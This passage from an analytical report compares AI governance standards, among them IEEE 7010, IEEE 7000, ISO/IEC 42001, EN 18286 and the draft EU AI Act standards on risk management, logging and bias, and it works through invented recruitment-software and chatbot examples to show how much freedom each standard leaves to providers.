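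The drafters knew that proving causes would be difficult. In 2019 Schiff, Murahwi and colleagues called high-quality causal evidence "challenging but optimal". IEEE 7010 includes the comparison with similar people, and Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues argue that trouble in proving causes should lead to "good faith efforts" to refine the methods rather than to abandoning assessment. That is sensible advice for a company, but it gives an assessor nothing definite to check, since a company can make a good-faith effort and still not know how its product affects people.

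### From a standard to a recommended practice

IEEE's *Wellbeing Metrics Standard for Ethical Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017), the form that authorised the work, set a larger initial aim for the project: a full standard. It would establish wellbeing metrics and a baseline for the data that AI systems themselves should analyse and include "in their programming and functioning" to increase wellbeing. The form justified the need for the standard by citing criticism of economic output as a measure of progress. A traffic jam, for example, raises GDP because cars burn more petrol, but few would argue that it makes the drivers happier. The new standard would supply common measures to "provably increase human wellbeing".

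The drafts that the IEEE lists alongside its *P7010/D4, Jan 2020* (2020) show that the title changed late, from "Draft Standard for Well-being Metrics" in October 2019 to "Draft Recommended Practice" by 2 January 2020. The IEEE's record of the finished document dates the project's approval to 7 November 2019, so the working group probably obtained a new authorisation between the two drafts. According to its published scope (IEEE, 2020), the document provides metrics that "facilitate the use" of the impact assessment.

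The 2017 form described what AI systems would do, whereas the published text describes what organisations should do. The change from "shall" to "should" also left little basis for the word "provably". Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues explain that a recommended practice is stronger than a guide, which describes how someone can do a thing, and weaker than a full standard, which describes how they must do it. They say the choice of a recommended practice reflected how much people still needed to learn about how AI affects wellbeing and how organisations could take account of it.

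### Why there is no pass mark

IEEE 7010 does not specify what level of loneliness is unacceptable, or how far an indicator may fall before a company has to act. The drafters' papers give several reasons against such thresholds. Too little was known in 2020 about AI's effects to set a defensible figure. Thresholds would also have to differ for a chatbot, a self-driving car and a sentencing tool, and the drafters wanted one process for all of them. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) adds that there is no one-to-one mapping from problems to remedies, and that a complete mapping is probably impossible. It identifies guidance as the most challenging part of the approach and proposes developing it separately for particular sectors and types of system.

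The attribution problem strengthens the case. The invented chatbot passes the clause "users' average loneliness shall not rise in the first six months", but a harmful one might pass too, because people who install a companion at a low point tend to recover. An app for people with a terminal illness might fail the clause while doing them a great deal of good. Havrda and Rakova warn that metrics "inherently lead to gaming", and a company could easily game this clause by surveying only people who had just been through a break-up.

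A pass mark would also require a way to combine the domains into one score. The chatbot's users were slightly less lonely but saw their friends less. Whether their wellbeing rose or fell overall depends on how much each change matters, and the definition includes both without weighting them.

Because no company can fail the assessment on its results, it is of limited use to people outside the company. A school choosing between two tutoring programs would learn that both suppliers had carried out the assessment, but not whether either program made children miserable. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues point out that following a voluntary standard can show good faith, reduce a company's liability and help it win government contracts. A company could gain these benefits by carrying out a careful assessment, finding alarming results and making only a token improvement.

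The drafters had good reasons not to fix an outcome, but those reasons apply less to the quality of the evidence. A committee could grade assessments much as IEEE 7001 grades transparency, with a low level for a before-and-after survey, a higher one for a comparison group and the highest for a randomised trial. It could also require each company to state in advance what result would make it change the product, and to publish what it found. Assessors could check all of this without setting an acceptable level of loneliness. Companies could still choose indicators on which they expected to do well, so the committee would also need a rule for choosing them, perhaps that the people interviewed in the first activity choose at least one.

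### Human rights and fairness

By 2020 there were many other ways to examine an AI system's ethics, and the drafters present IEEE 7010 as an addition to them. They describe it as consistent with a human rights perspective, and it places human rights indicators in the government domain. But rights and wellbeing indicators can conflict, because a right protects each person, whatever the benefit to others, while most indicators are averages. If a border agency's program unlawfully detained a few dozen people but shortened the queue for two million others, average satisfaction might well rise. A company would have to look at the human rights indicators separately and treat them as limits.

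The drafters are more critical of work on fairness, accountability and transparency. They think it concentrates on problems that seem technically tractable, above all bias and opacity in algorithms, and can miss wider effects on people's jobs or relationships. They propose that a company first use the impact assessment to find out which effects matter, then apply the technical tools to address them. For example, a bias test on the companion chatbot might show that it is equally attentive to men and women, but would not detect that users were spending fewer evenings with friends.

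Havrda and Rakova also try to bring the other principles into the assessment. For privacy, they would measure whether users know what data the system collects; for fairness, whether people feel discriminated against; and for human control, how easy people find it to opt out of an automated decision. These additions are practical, but they mostly record perceptions. If a hiring program rejects an applicant because of her postcode, she may never suspect it and would report no discrimination.

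### Trials, and the work on flourishing

Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues acknowledged that there were no examples or case studies of IEEE 7010 in use when it came out. The illustrations published since then are largely hypothetical. Havrda and Rakova describe a fictional "Company X" whose assistant suggests activities for parents and children. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues chose a real use of AI, identifying land for planting trees, but invented the indicators and actions of the company in their example.

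In the forestry example, an imagined company starts with a program that looks only for land where trees would store the most carbon. After talking to local people, conservationists and officials, it adds indicators from the United Nations' development goals, including the number of people who need treatment for neglected tropical diseases and the economic losses from disasters relative to global GDP. This wider view is an improvement, since a program that considers only carbon could easily recommend planting over land that an indigenous community uses. But no tree-planting company could detect its own effect on disaster losses relative to global GDP, so a borrowed indicator can easily be valid and relevant but useless for judging one product.

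Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues recommended in 2020 that the IEEE set up an industry group to help put IEEE 7010 into practice. The IEEE now has one, the *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, which is open to anyone. It uses "flourishing" to mean people's mental and physical wellbeing and the social, institutional and ecological conditions that sustain it. The initiative plans to produce implementation guides, recommended indicators, pilot projects and proposals for extending IEEE 7010. The IEEE describes flourishing as both a "north star" and a "measurable standard" for judging AI's effects. Unlike a general aim, a measurable standard needs at least an agreed scale, which the initiative has yet to supply. The IEEE has also returned to its earlier ambition of "provably" aligning its work with the increase of wellbeing.

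A second project, P7010.1, is meant to help companies apply IEEE 7010 to their environmental and social targets. According to the description in IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Environmental Social Governance (ESG) and Social Development Goal (SDG)*, the project will identify well-recognised indicators but will not set metrics. The IEEE authorised the project in November 2021 and still listed the text as work in progress in September 2026. The original working group has no active projects. The IEEE retires standards that nobody revises within ten years, so IEEE 7010 will need a revision by about 2030 to remain active. The initiative's pilots could provide the evidence for that revision.

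## Requirements on the organisation: IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

A standards committee can make a principle auditable by requiring a documented process. Even if auditors cannot measure how a product affects people's lives, they can check whether the company looked for harm, who looked, and what the company changed as a result. IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 all require documented processes, but they leave the company very different amounts of freedom.

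### From a stakeholder's value to a system requirement

IEEE 7000-2021 sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. The IEEE published it in September 2021, and ISO and the IEC adopted it the following year as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. It applies to any system, with or without AI. It prescribes how a project should identify the values at stake, rank them and turn them into requirements that engineers can build and test, but not which values a product must serve.

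The supplier of a recruitment program would first describe how employers will use it and whom it will affect, including applicants as well as paying customers. The project team would then consult these people and consider the program's benefits and harms (utilitarian ethics), its effects on people's character (virtue ethics) and the duties it might breach (duty ethics). In one interview, an applicant who spent two years caring for her father says she expects the program to count those years against her. The table uses invented entries to trace her remark through the supplier's records.

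| Link in the chain | Entry for the recruitment program |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder's concern | "I was looking after my father, and the software will read that as two years of doing nothing" |
| Core value | Fairness |
| How the value shows itself in this system | A career break taken to care for someone does not count against the applicant |
| Ethical value requirement | The program shall not rank applicants lower because they have spent time caring for a relative |
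| System requirement | In 500 pairs of applications that differ only in a two-year career break, the two ranks shall differ by at most three places in 100 for at least 95% of pairs |

An ethical value requirement states what is needed to uphold the value in this particular system. It can lead to organisational measures as well as technical ones, so the supplier might require its customers to train their recruiters. The system requirement is the first entry that an engineer can test. The project keeps the values, rankings and decisions in a value register, which lets an assessor trace the chain in both directions. For example, the assessor can find the interview that led to the test on 500 pairs, or check which concerns raised in the interviews never became requirements and why.

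The chain can still go wrong at either end. A rival supplier that heard the same complaint could rank speed above fairness, and would probably still conform to IEEE 7000 if it recorded its reasons. Assessors would agree that its register was complete even if they disagreed with the ranking. The program could also pass the test on two-year breaks and still penalise five-year breaks, because the requirement is narrower than the value it came from. The standard makes both problems easier to find, but only if somebody reads the register critically, which a supplier's own staff may be reluctant to do.

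### Clauses, controls and the statement of applicability

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and it applies to the whole organisation rather than to one design project. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements.

| Clause | What the organisation has to do |
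|---|---|
| 4. Context | Establish what affects its use of AI, who has an interest in it and what the management system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set objectives, assess and treat risks, and assess the impact of its AI systems on people and societies |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff, communication and controlled documents |
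| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the risk and impact assessments at intervals or after significant changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet requirements and keep improving the system |

ISO's standards on quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) have the same seven headings, so a company that already follows one of them can reuse much of its paperwork.

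Annex A adds 38 controls (measures for dealing with risk) in nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate an AI system and to specify the criteria. Another requires it to give outsiders a way to report a system's adverse effects.

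To conform to ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, but it can leave out controls listed in Annex A. It uses its risk assessment to decide which controls it needs, then checks its choice against Annex A in case it has missed a necessary one. It may also add controls of its own. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives a reason for including or excluding each control. Management approves the risk treatment plan and accepts the risks that remain.

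Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation can exclude a control for two main reasons: its risk assessment did not find the control necessary, or no law or other external requirement calls for it. A hospital that buys scheduling software and develops none can sensibly exclude the control on documenting an AI system's design. More questionably, the recruitment supplier might exclude the reporting channel for outsiders because it assumed in its risk assessment that complaints would arrive through the employers who use the program. The auditor can object if the supplier listed undetected discrimination as a serious danger in the same assessment. If the supplier rated that danger as low, the exclusion is consistent with the assessment, and rejected applicants have no channel for complaining to the supplier directly.

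Much therefore depends on the risk assessment, for which the organisation sets its own criteria. This is reasonable in a voluntary standard for every kind of organisation, since 38 compulsory controls would suit few of them, but it is awkward in a standard that supports a law. Smith cites selecting from the list of controls in ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of the arbitrary choices that a harmonised standard may not allow.

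### One hiring system, two kinds of risk

ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate to support Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. But in May 2024 the EU's AI Office indicated that the standard did not fully match the final Act. The European Commission rejected it for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk and in what their management systems are for.

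ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The organisation looks for anything that might help or hinder its AI objectives. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public-comment draft of EN 18286, follows the Act. It defines harm as injury to health, interference with people's fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment.

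Invented figures can illustrate the difference. The recruitment program screens 40,000 applicants a year and wrongly marks down career breaks, so 600 people a year miss interviews they should have had. The supplier's lawyers put the chance of a successful claim at 2% a year and its cost at €500,000, which makes the expected loss €10,000 a year. Retraining the model would cost €80,000, while the expected loss over five years is only €50,000, so a manager who thinks only of the firm would leave the program alone.

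For the applicants, the harm is close to certain and happens 600 times a year. The draft's notes on severity mention the number of people affected, whether anyone can remedy the harm, and people who are disproportionately at risk. Women take more of these breaks than men, so the program may also discriminate by sex. The low probability of a lawsuit does not reduce this harm and may increase it, because the firm has less reason to look for it.

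The example slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. A risk assessment under the standard must consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation, and the impact assessment in clause 6 covers people outside the organisation. A supplier that recorded only the €10,000 would be applying the standard badly. But a supplier that also recorded the 600 applicants could still weigh the consequences for them against its own objectives, under criteria it had chosen, and its management could accept the remaining risk.

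For this reason, the Commission's point about objectives seems stronger than its point about definitions. European committees could have amended a definition more easily than they could have changed what the whole management system is meant to achieve. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, describes managing risks to an organisation's objectives as fundamentally different from addressing risks to individuals, and wants the AI Act's standards to focus on individuals. It also wants the standards to add a product perspective to the organisational perspective of existing international documents.

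Freshfields, a law firm, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 also contains some provisions with no equivalent in the Act, such as the duty of top management to establish an AI policy. A company can therefore do more than the Act requires in one respect and less in another, and a certificate for the whole standard does not show where it does more and where it does less.

### What EN 18286 requires instead

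EN 18286 takes its objectives from the law instead of from the organisation. It defines quality as the characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9001, quality also includes meeting customers' expectations. If an employer were satisfied with a recruitment program that rejects every applicant with a career break, that satisfaction would not count towards the program's quality under EN 18286.

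*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) divides the standard into two layers. The organisational layer covers management's responsibilities, planning, staff and reviews, and the other follows each AI system from design to retirement. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli all work for BSI, the British standards body, which sells certification and training in this field and so has an interest in customers wanting both standards. Their comparison is still useful. In the table, the middle column summarises their view of ISO/IEC 42001 and the last column gives the corresponding requirements in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286.

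| What Article 17 needs | ISO/IEC 42001, according to Naderi and colleagues | EN 18286, October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | A documented way of meeting each essential requirement |
| Design, verification and validation of each system | Process-level requirements, with selectable controls | Verifiable requirements, and test plans with limits for accepting results |
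| Data management | Selectable controls | Procedures from acquiring data to retaining them |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each system until it is no longer in use |
| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing | Reports to authorities within two, ten or 15 days |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing | Defined procedures, and documents on request |

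"Nothing" slightly overstates the gap on incidents, because one of the Annex A controls in ISO/IEC 42001 requires a plan for telling users about them. However, that control doesn't set a deadline for telling the authorities. Draft EN 18286's own comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 also shows gaps. It lists counterparts for most of the main clauses but leaves blanks beside the compliance strategy and the clause on operation and control.

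Under the draft, the recruitment supplier would first decide how to meet each of the Act's essential requirements. It could use a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, common specifications adopted by the Commission, another standard or its own solution. If it chose one of the last two, it would have to justify the choice and supply objective evidence that it meets the requirement.

It then translates the law into requirements for this one program. These must be complete, unambiguous, consistent with each other and possible to verify or validate. Test plans must set numerical limits or other verifiable acceptance criteria, and describe the conditions so that somebody else can reproduce the test. The supplier must finish validation before it sells the program.

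If the program runs on a language model rented from another company, the firm selling the program must keep that model under the control of its quality management system and document how it does so. A firm of twelve people may find this difficult when the model's developer is much larger and can replace the model at short notice. The draft requires the firm to monitor and re-evaluate its suppliers, but this gives it no power over them.

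After the sale, the supplier monitors the program and has to use feedback from the people it affects. A breach of the legal obligations that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination by the program could trigger the 15-day reporting deadline. Shorter deadlines apply to deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. If the program does not conform, the supplier has to tell those concerned what it has done to correct this, which can include disabling or recalling the program.

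Some passages in the draft are much weaker. When a provider decides on a system's purpose, and again when it validates the system, it only "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. An example beside the validation provision calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing AI for recruitment. The example is not binding, so a provider could consider consultation, decide against it and still conform. The provisions on environmental impact and on confidential channels for staff to raise concerns are also recommendations or options. This is a step back from IEEE 7000, in which the system's requirements come from the conversation with the carer.

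The published scope, as given in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), adds a sentence to the October draft's scope stating that the standard is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems. The addition is sensible because defining quality as compliance means little where the law requires little. Naderi and colleagues judged that, for other providers, about 47% of the clauses remain fully assessable, 37% need reinterpretation and 16% lose their meaning. They write that the quality such a provider has certified "collapses toward an empty statement" unless it declares which requirements it has measured itself against.

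### What Annex ZA covers

Annex ZA of EN 18286 sets out what the presumption of conformity covers. The October 2025 draft gives a clause for each of the thirteen points in Article 17(1), from the compliance strategy to the accountability of management and staff. Article 17(1)(g) requires a risk management system, but the standard covers this point only if the provider uses a system that complies with Article 9. EN 18286 does not explain how to build one, though the draft mentions another standard, prEN 18228, as a possible way to do it.

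The annex marks Article 17(2) as "not covered". That paragraph makes implementation of the quality management system proportionate to the provider's size, without lowering the level of protection. The standard therefore does not specify how much less a five-person company may do than a multinational. Smith reports that the drafters tried to avoid requirements unsuitable for small firms, but they set none that vary with size.

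The draft annex lists only the first sentence of Article 11, on technical documentation. That sentence requires a provider to draw up the documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The annex omits the rest of the article, including what the documentation must contain. A provider could therefore follow EN 18286, have its documents ready on time and still have to show separately that they contain what the Act requires.

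In its standardisation request, the European Commission summarises the presumption of conformity as applying to the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which excludes Article 17. The draft standard's own list of essential requirements also omits quality management, yet its Annex ZA puts Article 17 under the heading "Essential Requirements". A strict lawyer could question how much weight the annex's entries carry. In practice, an authority would struggle to dismiss a standard that the Commission had requested for Article 17, assessed and then cited.

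However a court might read the annex, EN 18286 gives a provider no presumption that its program is accurate, resistant to errors or open to effective human oversight, which are the qualities applicants care about most. Articles 14 and 15 set those requirements, and other standards address them.

### An organisational standard under a product law

The draft of EN 18286 has subclauses called "Resources" and "Competence", although the Commission's checklist discourages clauses on a company's competence or resources. The provider has to ensure that its staff are competent "on the basis of education, training or experience", and two assessors could easily disagree about whether a week's course in discrimination law is enough for a data scientist.

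Article 17 left the drafters little choice about this, but the second layer moves the standard partway towards the checklist by tying the organisation's procedures to particular systems. An auditor can select one version of the recruitment program and ask for its requirements, test limits and results. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the same auditor might find that the company had a good testing policy but learn little about the program.

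But the provider chooses the limits. One provider might accept a test result if a career break lowers an applicant's ranking by no more than two places in 100, while another might allow fifteen. Both have set a numerical limit. An assessor can require the second provider to explain how fifteen places follows from the law and its risk assessment, and may find the explanation weak, but EN 18286 contains no figure to compare it with. Another assessor might accept the same explanation. The clause is therefore not strictly auditable on this point, and it leaves providers some of the freedom that kept ISO/IEC 42001 out of the EU's scheme.

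This freedom is narrower than a choice among controls, because a provider cannot skip testing and must derive its limits from the law. It is also hard to avoid in a standard that covers recruitment, medical devices and power grids. Only standards on particular properties or uses could set the figures. Until those are available, a provider can conform to EN 18286 with much looser limits than a competitor's.

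### Good paperwork and harmful systems

Critics of process standards have in mind cases like the supplier that accepts a loss of fifteen places. It could keep flawless records of its interviews, tests, reviews and training courses while its program went on rejecting people who had looked after their parents. Its certificate might reassure employers who would otherwise have run their own checks.

In a real case from medical devices, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse spent years filling breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier acting as a notified body (an independent assessor designated by an EU state), audited the company's quality system during that time. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law then in force to make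 unannounced inspections or test devices, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The manufacturer deceived its auditors, so the case is about fraud as well as the limits of process audits. However, testing implants bought from a hospital's stock could have exposed the silicone regardless of what was in the company's records.

Defenders of process standards can reply that for many AI systems nobody has an equivalent of that test. An employer learns how well its hires perform, but never how the rejected applicants would have done. An assessor therefore could not determine, for even one customer, whether a program met a clause such as "the program shall reject no more than 5% of suitable applicants", although that clause sounds tougher than anything in EN 18286. The assessor can check whether the supplier ran the paired test, investigated complaints and corrected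 the faults it found. The records also provide evidence that a committee will need to set a defensible limit later.

In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC welcomes EN 18286 because it turns legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify, and expects stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI to follow. That expectation assumes that better processes lead to less harm, which is plausible, since a company that looks for discrimination is more likely to find it. But nobody can check whether a process reduces a harm that can't be measured, so the argument for process requirements has the least evidence behind it in the cases where committees most need that argument. Researchers could test the assumption where outcomes are measurable, for instance by comparing error rates in transcription software from companies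 with and without a quality management system of this kind.

The reply also fails where a measurement already exists. A laboratory can already run the paired test on career breaks, so a committee that required only "a procedure for assessing bias" in recruitment software could not claim that outcomes can't be measured. The reason would be that its members could not agree on a number or did not want one.

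Process requirements also differ in whether they can stop a system from being released or used. Under IEEE 7010, a company can find that its chatbot isolates people and keep selling it. The EN 18286 draft requires the provider to set acceptance limits, complete validation before release, and either correct a system that fails to conform or take it out of use. The provider can still set generous limits, but an auditor can hold it to the limits it has written down.

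## Requirements on the system: risk, logging, accuracy and bias

EN 18286 leaves providers to set their own test limits. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation is managed, not how its models perform in tests. JTC 21 is also writing standards for the AI system itself, to support Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, but the drafts mostly contain rules for how providers should set their own limits.

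### What the Commission asked for

In its 2025 standardisation request, the European Commission asks for specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance with the Act. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods of assessing compliance. They must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. A committee therefore can't require a technique that only two university laboratories have mastered, even if it works better than any commercial alternative.

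For most areas the Commission asks for little more than that the standards cover every element of the relevant article. It gives the most detail on accuracy, where the standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels. Providers can therefore choose their own figures partly because the request allows it, and not only because committees are cautious. But the Commission also wants metrics and "suitably defined levels" for certain kinds of system "where justified", so a committee could set a figure for, say, recruitment software.

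The table shows the request alongside the drafts (the prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard). The last column gives the latest recorded stage as of December 2026. It is based on the July list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, and on other catalogues, such as *AI Risk Management* (2026) from Germany's DIN.

| Area | What the standard has to cover | Draft | Latest recorded stage |
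|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A continuous process over the system's whole life | prEN 18228 | Public comment from 7 May 2026; DIN took German comments until 11 November |
| Datasets (Article 10) | Governance and quality of data | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Datasets: still in preparation in July. Bias: German edition of the draft dated November 2026 |
| Logging (Article 12) | Automatic record-keeping | prEN 18229-1 | Public comment from 28 May 2026 |
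| Accuracy (Article 15) | Metrics and levels that the provider selects, declares and validates | prEN 18229-4 | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | No current title names it | Formerly in a joint draft with accuracy |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Resistance to attack, taking account of EU rules for digital products | prEN 18282 | Lithuania took comments on CEN's draft until 14 July 2026 |

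Accuracy and robustness used to share a draft, prEN 18229-2. In February 2026 ETUC reported that the working group's final version was about to go to the Commission for review. By July that number belonged to a draft on transparency, and in August DIN, Germany's standards body, opened a separate project for accuracy, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The accuracy standard, which will matter most to a wrongly rejected applicant, is therefore among the furthest from completion. The committees still have some time, since the Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

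### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

The draft on risk management went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives its text. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights but excludes risks to the organisation, so a recruitment supplier could not use it to weigh the cost of a lawsuit against the cost of retraining its model.

Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, as in the Act. In the recruitment program, the hazard might be that the model has learned to treat a gap in employment as a sign of poor work. The hazardous situation arises when a former carer applies to an employer that reads only the top twenty applications, and the harm is discrimination against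 her. The provider can intervene early, by retraining the model, or later, by making the employer read every application that shows a gap in employment.

Article 9 of the Act sets an order for such measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give users information and, where appropriate, training. The order matters because a warning in the manual is the cheapest measure and the easiest to ignore. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, notes that users must ensure their staff follow the controls and instructions, but a busy recruiter may not follow them.

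Residual risk is the risk that remains after these measures. The provider evaluates each residual risk separately and then all of them together, since several tolerable risks may fall on the same person. Article 9 requires both results to be acceptable, so a provider may not put a system on the market if it fails either evaluation.

The draft's test for acceptable risk is less strict than it looks because the provider decides what is acceptable. The draft requires the provider to establish "objective criteria" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted "in a given context based on the current values of society". The provider's management must adopt a policy for setting the criteria, and the provider then follows a process to establish and update them.

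As with the test limits in EN 18286, two providers can choose very different criteria. If one allows one in 1,000 applicants to lose an interview because of a career break and another allows one in 50, then with 40,000 applicants a year, the first accepts 40 lost interviews and the second 800. An assessor can measure whether each program meets its criterion, but would struggle to show that 40 fits the values of society better than 800.

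This arrangement has a precedent in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which leaves acceptable levels of risk to the manufacturer in almost the same words. Device manufacturers have worked with it for years, but they can also consult standards for particular devices and a long record of injuries. A maker of recruitment software has neither, so the same wording gives it more freedom.

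### Fundamental rights as a kind of harm

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a Joint Research Centre analysis which found that the AI Act's inclusion of fundamental rights is unique among product standards of this type. Crash-helmet standards, for example, deal with head injuries but not privacy. The paper also reports that this inclusion creates new challenges for the bodies that assess conformity.

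Like the draft of EN 18286, the risk management draft counts "interference" with fundamental rights as a harm. Interference means impairing the protection that a right provides, whether or not it causes further damage. In the draft's example, accessing someone's personal information without consent interferes with their privacy even if nothing else happens. People's perceptions are relevant but not decisive, because victims of covert surveillance may never learn of it. A program that discriminates against an applicant therefore harms her under this definition, even if she never suspects it.

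The definition is awkward to combine with probability. A provider can estimate how often a system will fail and injure someone, but a system may interfere with privacy even when it works as intended. If the recruitment program infers people's health from their career breaks, it does so for everyone with a break, so the probability of interference for those people is 100%. The provider then has to ask whether the interference is justified.

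The draft distinguishes absolute rights, such as the prohibition of torture, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, from qualified rights, such as privacy, where the law permits interference under certain conditions. For a qualified right, the provider must judge, much as a court would, whether the interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate. For an absolute right, no level of infringement is acceptable, but no test can prove that the probability of infringement is zero. Even 3,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 1,000.

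*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) concludes that quantifying risks to rights is compatible with protecting those rights. However, it argues that the "combination" of probability and severity in the Act requires more than multiplying the two, and calls for a balancing analysis in which the assessor weighs the risk to rights against the system's intended purpose.

A hypothetical example supports that reading. Suppose one program wrongly rejects 400 of 40,000 applicants at random, and another also wrongly rejects 400, all of them former carers. If losing an interview is equally severe for everyone, multiplying likelihood by severity gives both programs the same risk, but only the second may be discriminating unlawfully. The count is still useful because nobody can weigh a burden without knowing how many people bear it. Balancing is closer to the law than multiplication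 is, but it is harder for a standards committee to turn into an auditable requirement, because two competent lawyers may agree on every figure and still strike the balance differently.

The draft gives guidance on setting criteria for interferences with rights, but puts it in Annex C, which is informative, so an assessor could not fail a provider for ignoring it.

### Logging

Clauses on logging are easier to audit because an assessor can run the system and look for the record. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, a system "shall" be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale. They must also help the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

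The definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. If the recruitment program is supposed to alert a recruiter whenever it rejects someone with a career break, a missing alert counts as an event. The logs must also let an authority or the provider check that the system was running the version placed on the market, which helps when a supplier replaces the version the auditor tested.

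The provider decides how much traceability the system's purpose calls for, then answers set questions about the hazardous situations it has identified. One question is whether the harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. The Commission's checklist allows conditional requirements like this if the condition is objective. "Irreversible" is objective enough when the harm is a death, but less so when it is a lost interview, which the employer could rearrange unless it has already filled the post. The retention period is also hard to express in months, because rejected applicants may recognise a pattern only years later, when they compare experiences. Keeping everyone's data until then creates a privacy risk.

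The draft is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. It has separate clauses on recording the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the results. The committee could work from Article 12, where the legislators had already listed these items.

For other systems, the choice of events to log depends on the risk assessment. If the recruitment supplier never identified career breaks as a hazard, it may not log the data that would reveal the problem. The logging draft therefore lists the risk management draft as a normative reference, which means that some of that draft's content is part of the logging requirements. The risk management draft refers back to prEN 18229-1, under an old title that also covers transparency and human oversight. In its request, the Commission told the committees to avoid chains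 of such references, but these two drafts refer to each other. The drafters can easily correct the title, but the two drafts would still depend on each other, because a provider needs logs to learn which risks it missed.

### Datasets and unwanted bias

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. CEN's draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284, will define metrics and methods for assessing these qualities. A committee can specify how to measure the difference between a dataset and a population, but the relevant population depends on what the provider sells. For example, data from Portuguese hospitals might represent applicants for nursing jobs in Lisbon well but barely represent warehouse workers in Warsaw.

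The dataset draft relies on the bias draft, prEN 18283, which covers bias from data and from design choices such as the algorithm. Its scope, as given by CEN, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. This wording is attractive because a program that ranks applicants has to favour some of them, and the specification separates intended preferences, such as a translation agency's legitimate preference for Polish speakers, from the rest.

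But a provider writing a specification must also choose between kinds of fairness. Suppose a panel of recruiters considers 40 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants suitable. If the program forwards 90% of the suitable applicants in each group and nobody else, it forwards 36 men and 18 women. The provider would find no bias if it had specified that suitable applicants should have an equal chance of being forwarded, but a large bias if it had specified equal selection rates. To equalize the rates without changing the total, the program would have to forward 27 of each, which would mean turning away at least 13 suitable men and forwarding at least seven women whom the panel thought unsuitable. The panel may also have undervalued the women, and neither measure would reveal that.

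The scope ties the draft to "the context of the AI Act", and discrimination law still applies, so a provider cannot make unlawful discrimination acceptable by specifying it. Effects that nobody considered are a greater danger. If a provider's specification does not mention carers, for example, an assessor has no stated preference to compare the results with. Requiring providers to test for a fixed list of groups, in addition to any they name themselves, would reduce this danger.

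### Why the standards seldom fix a number

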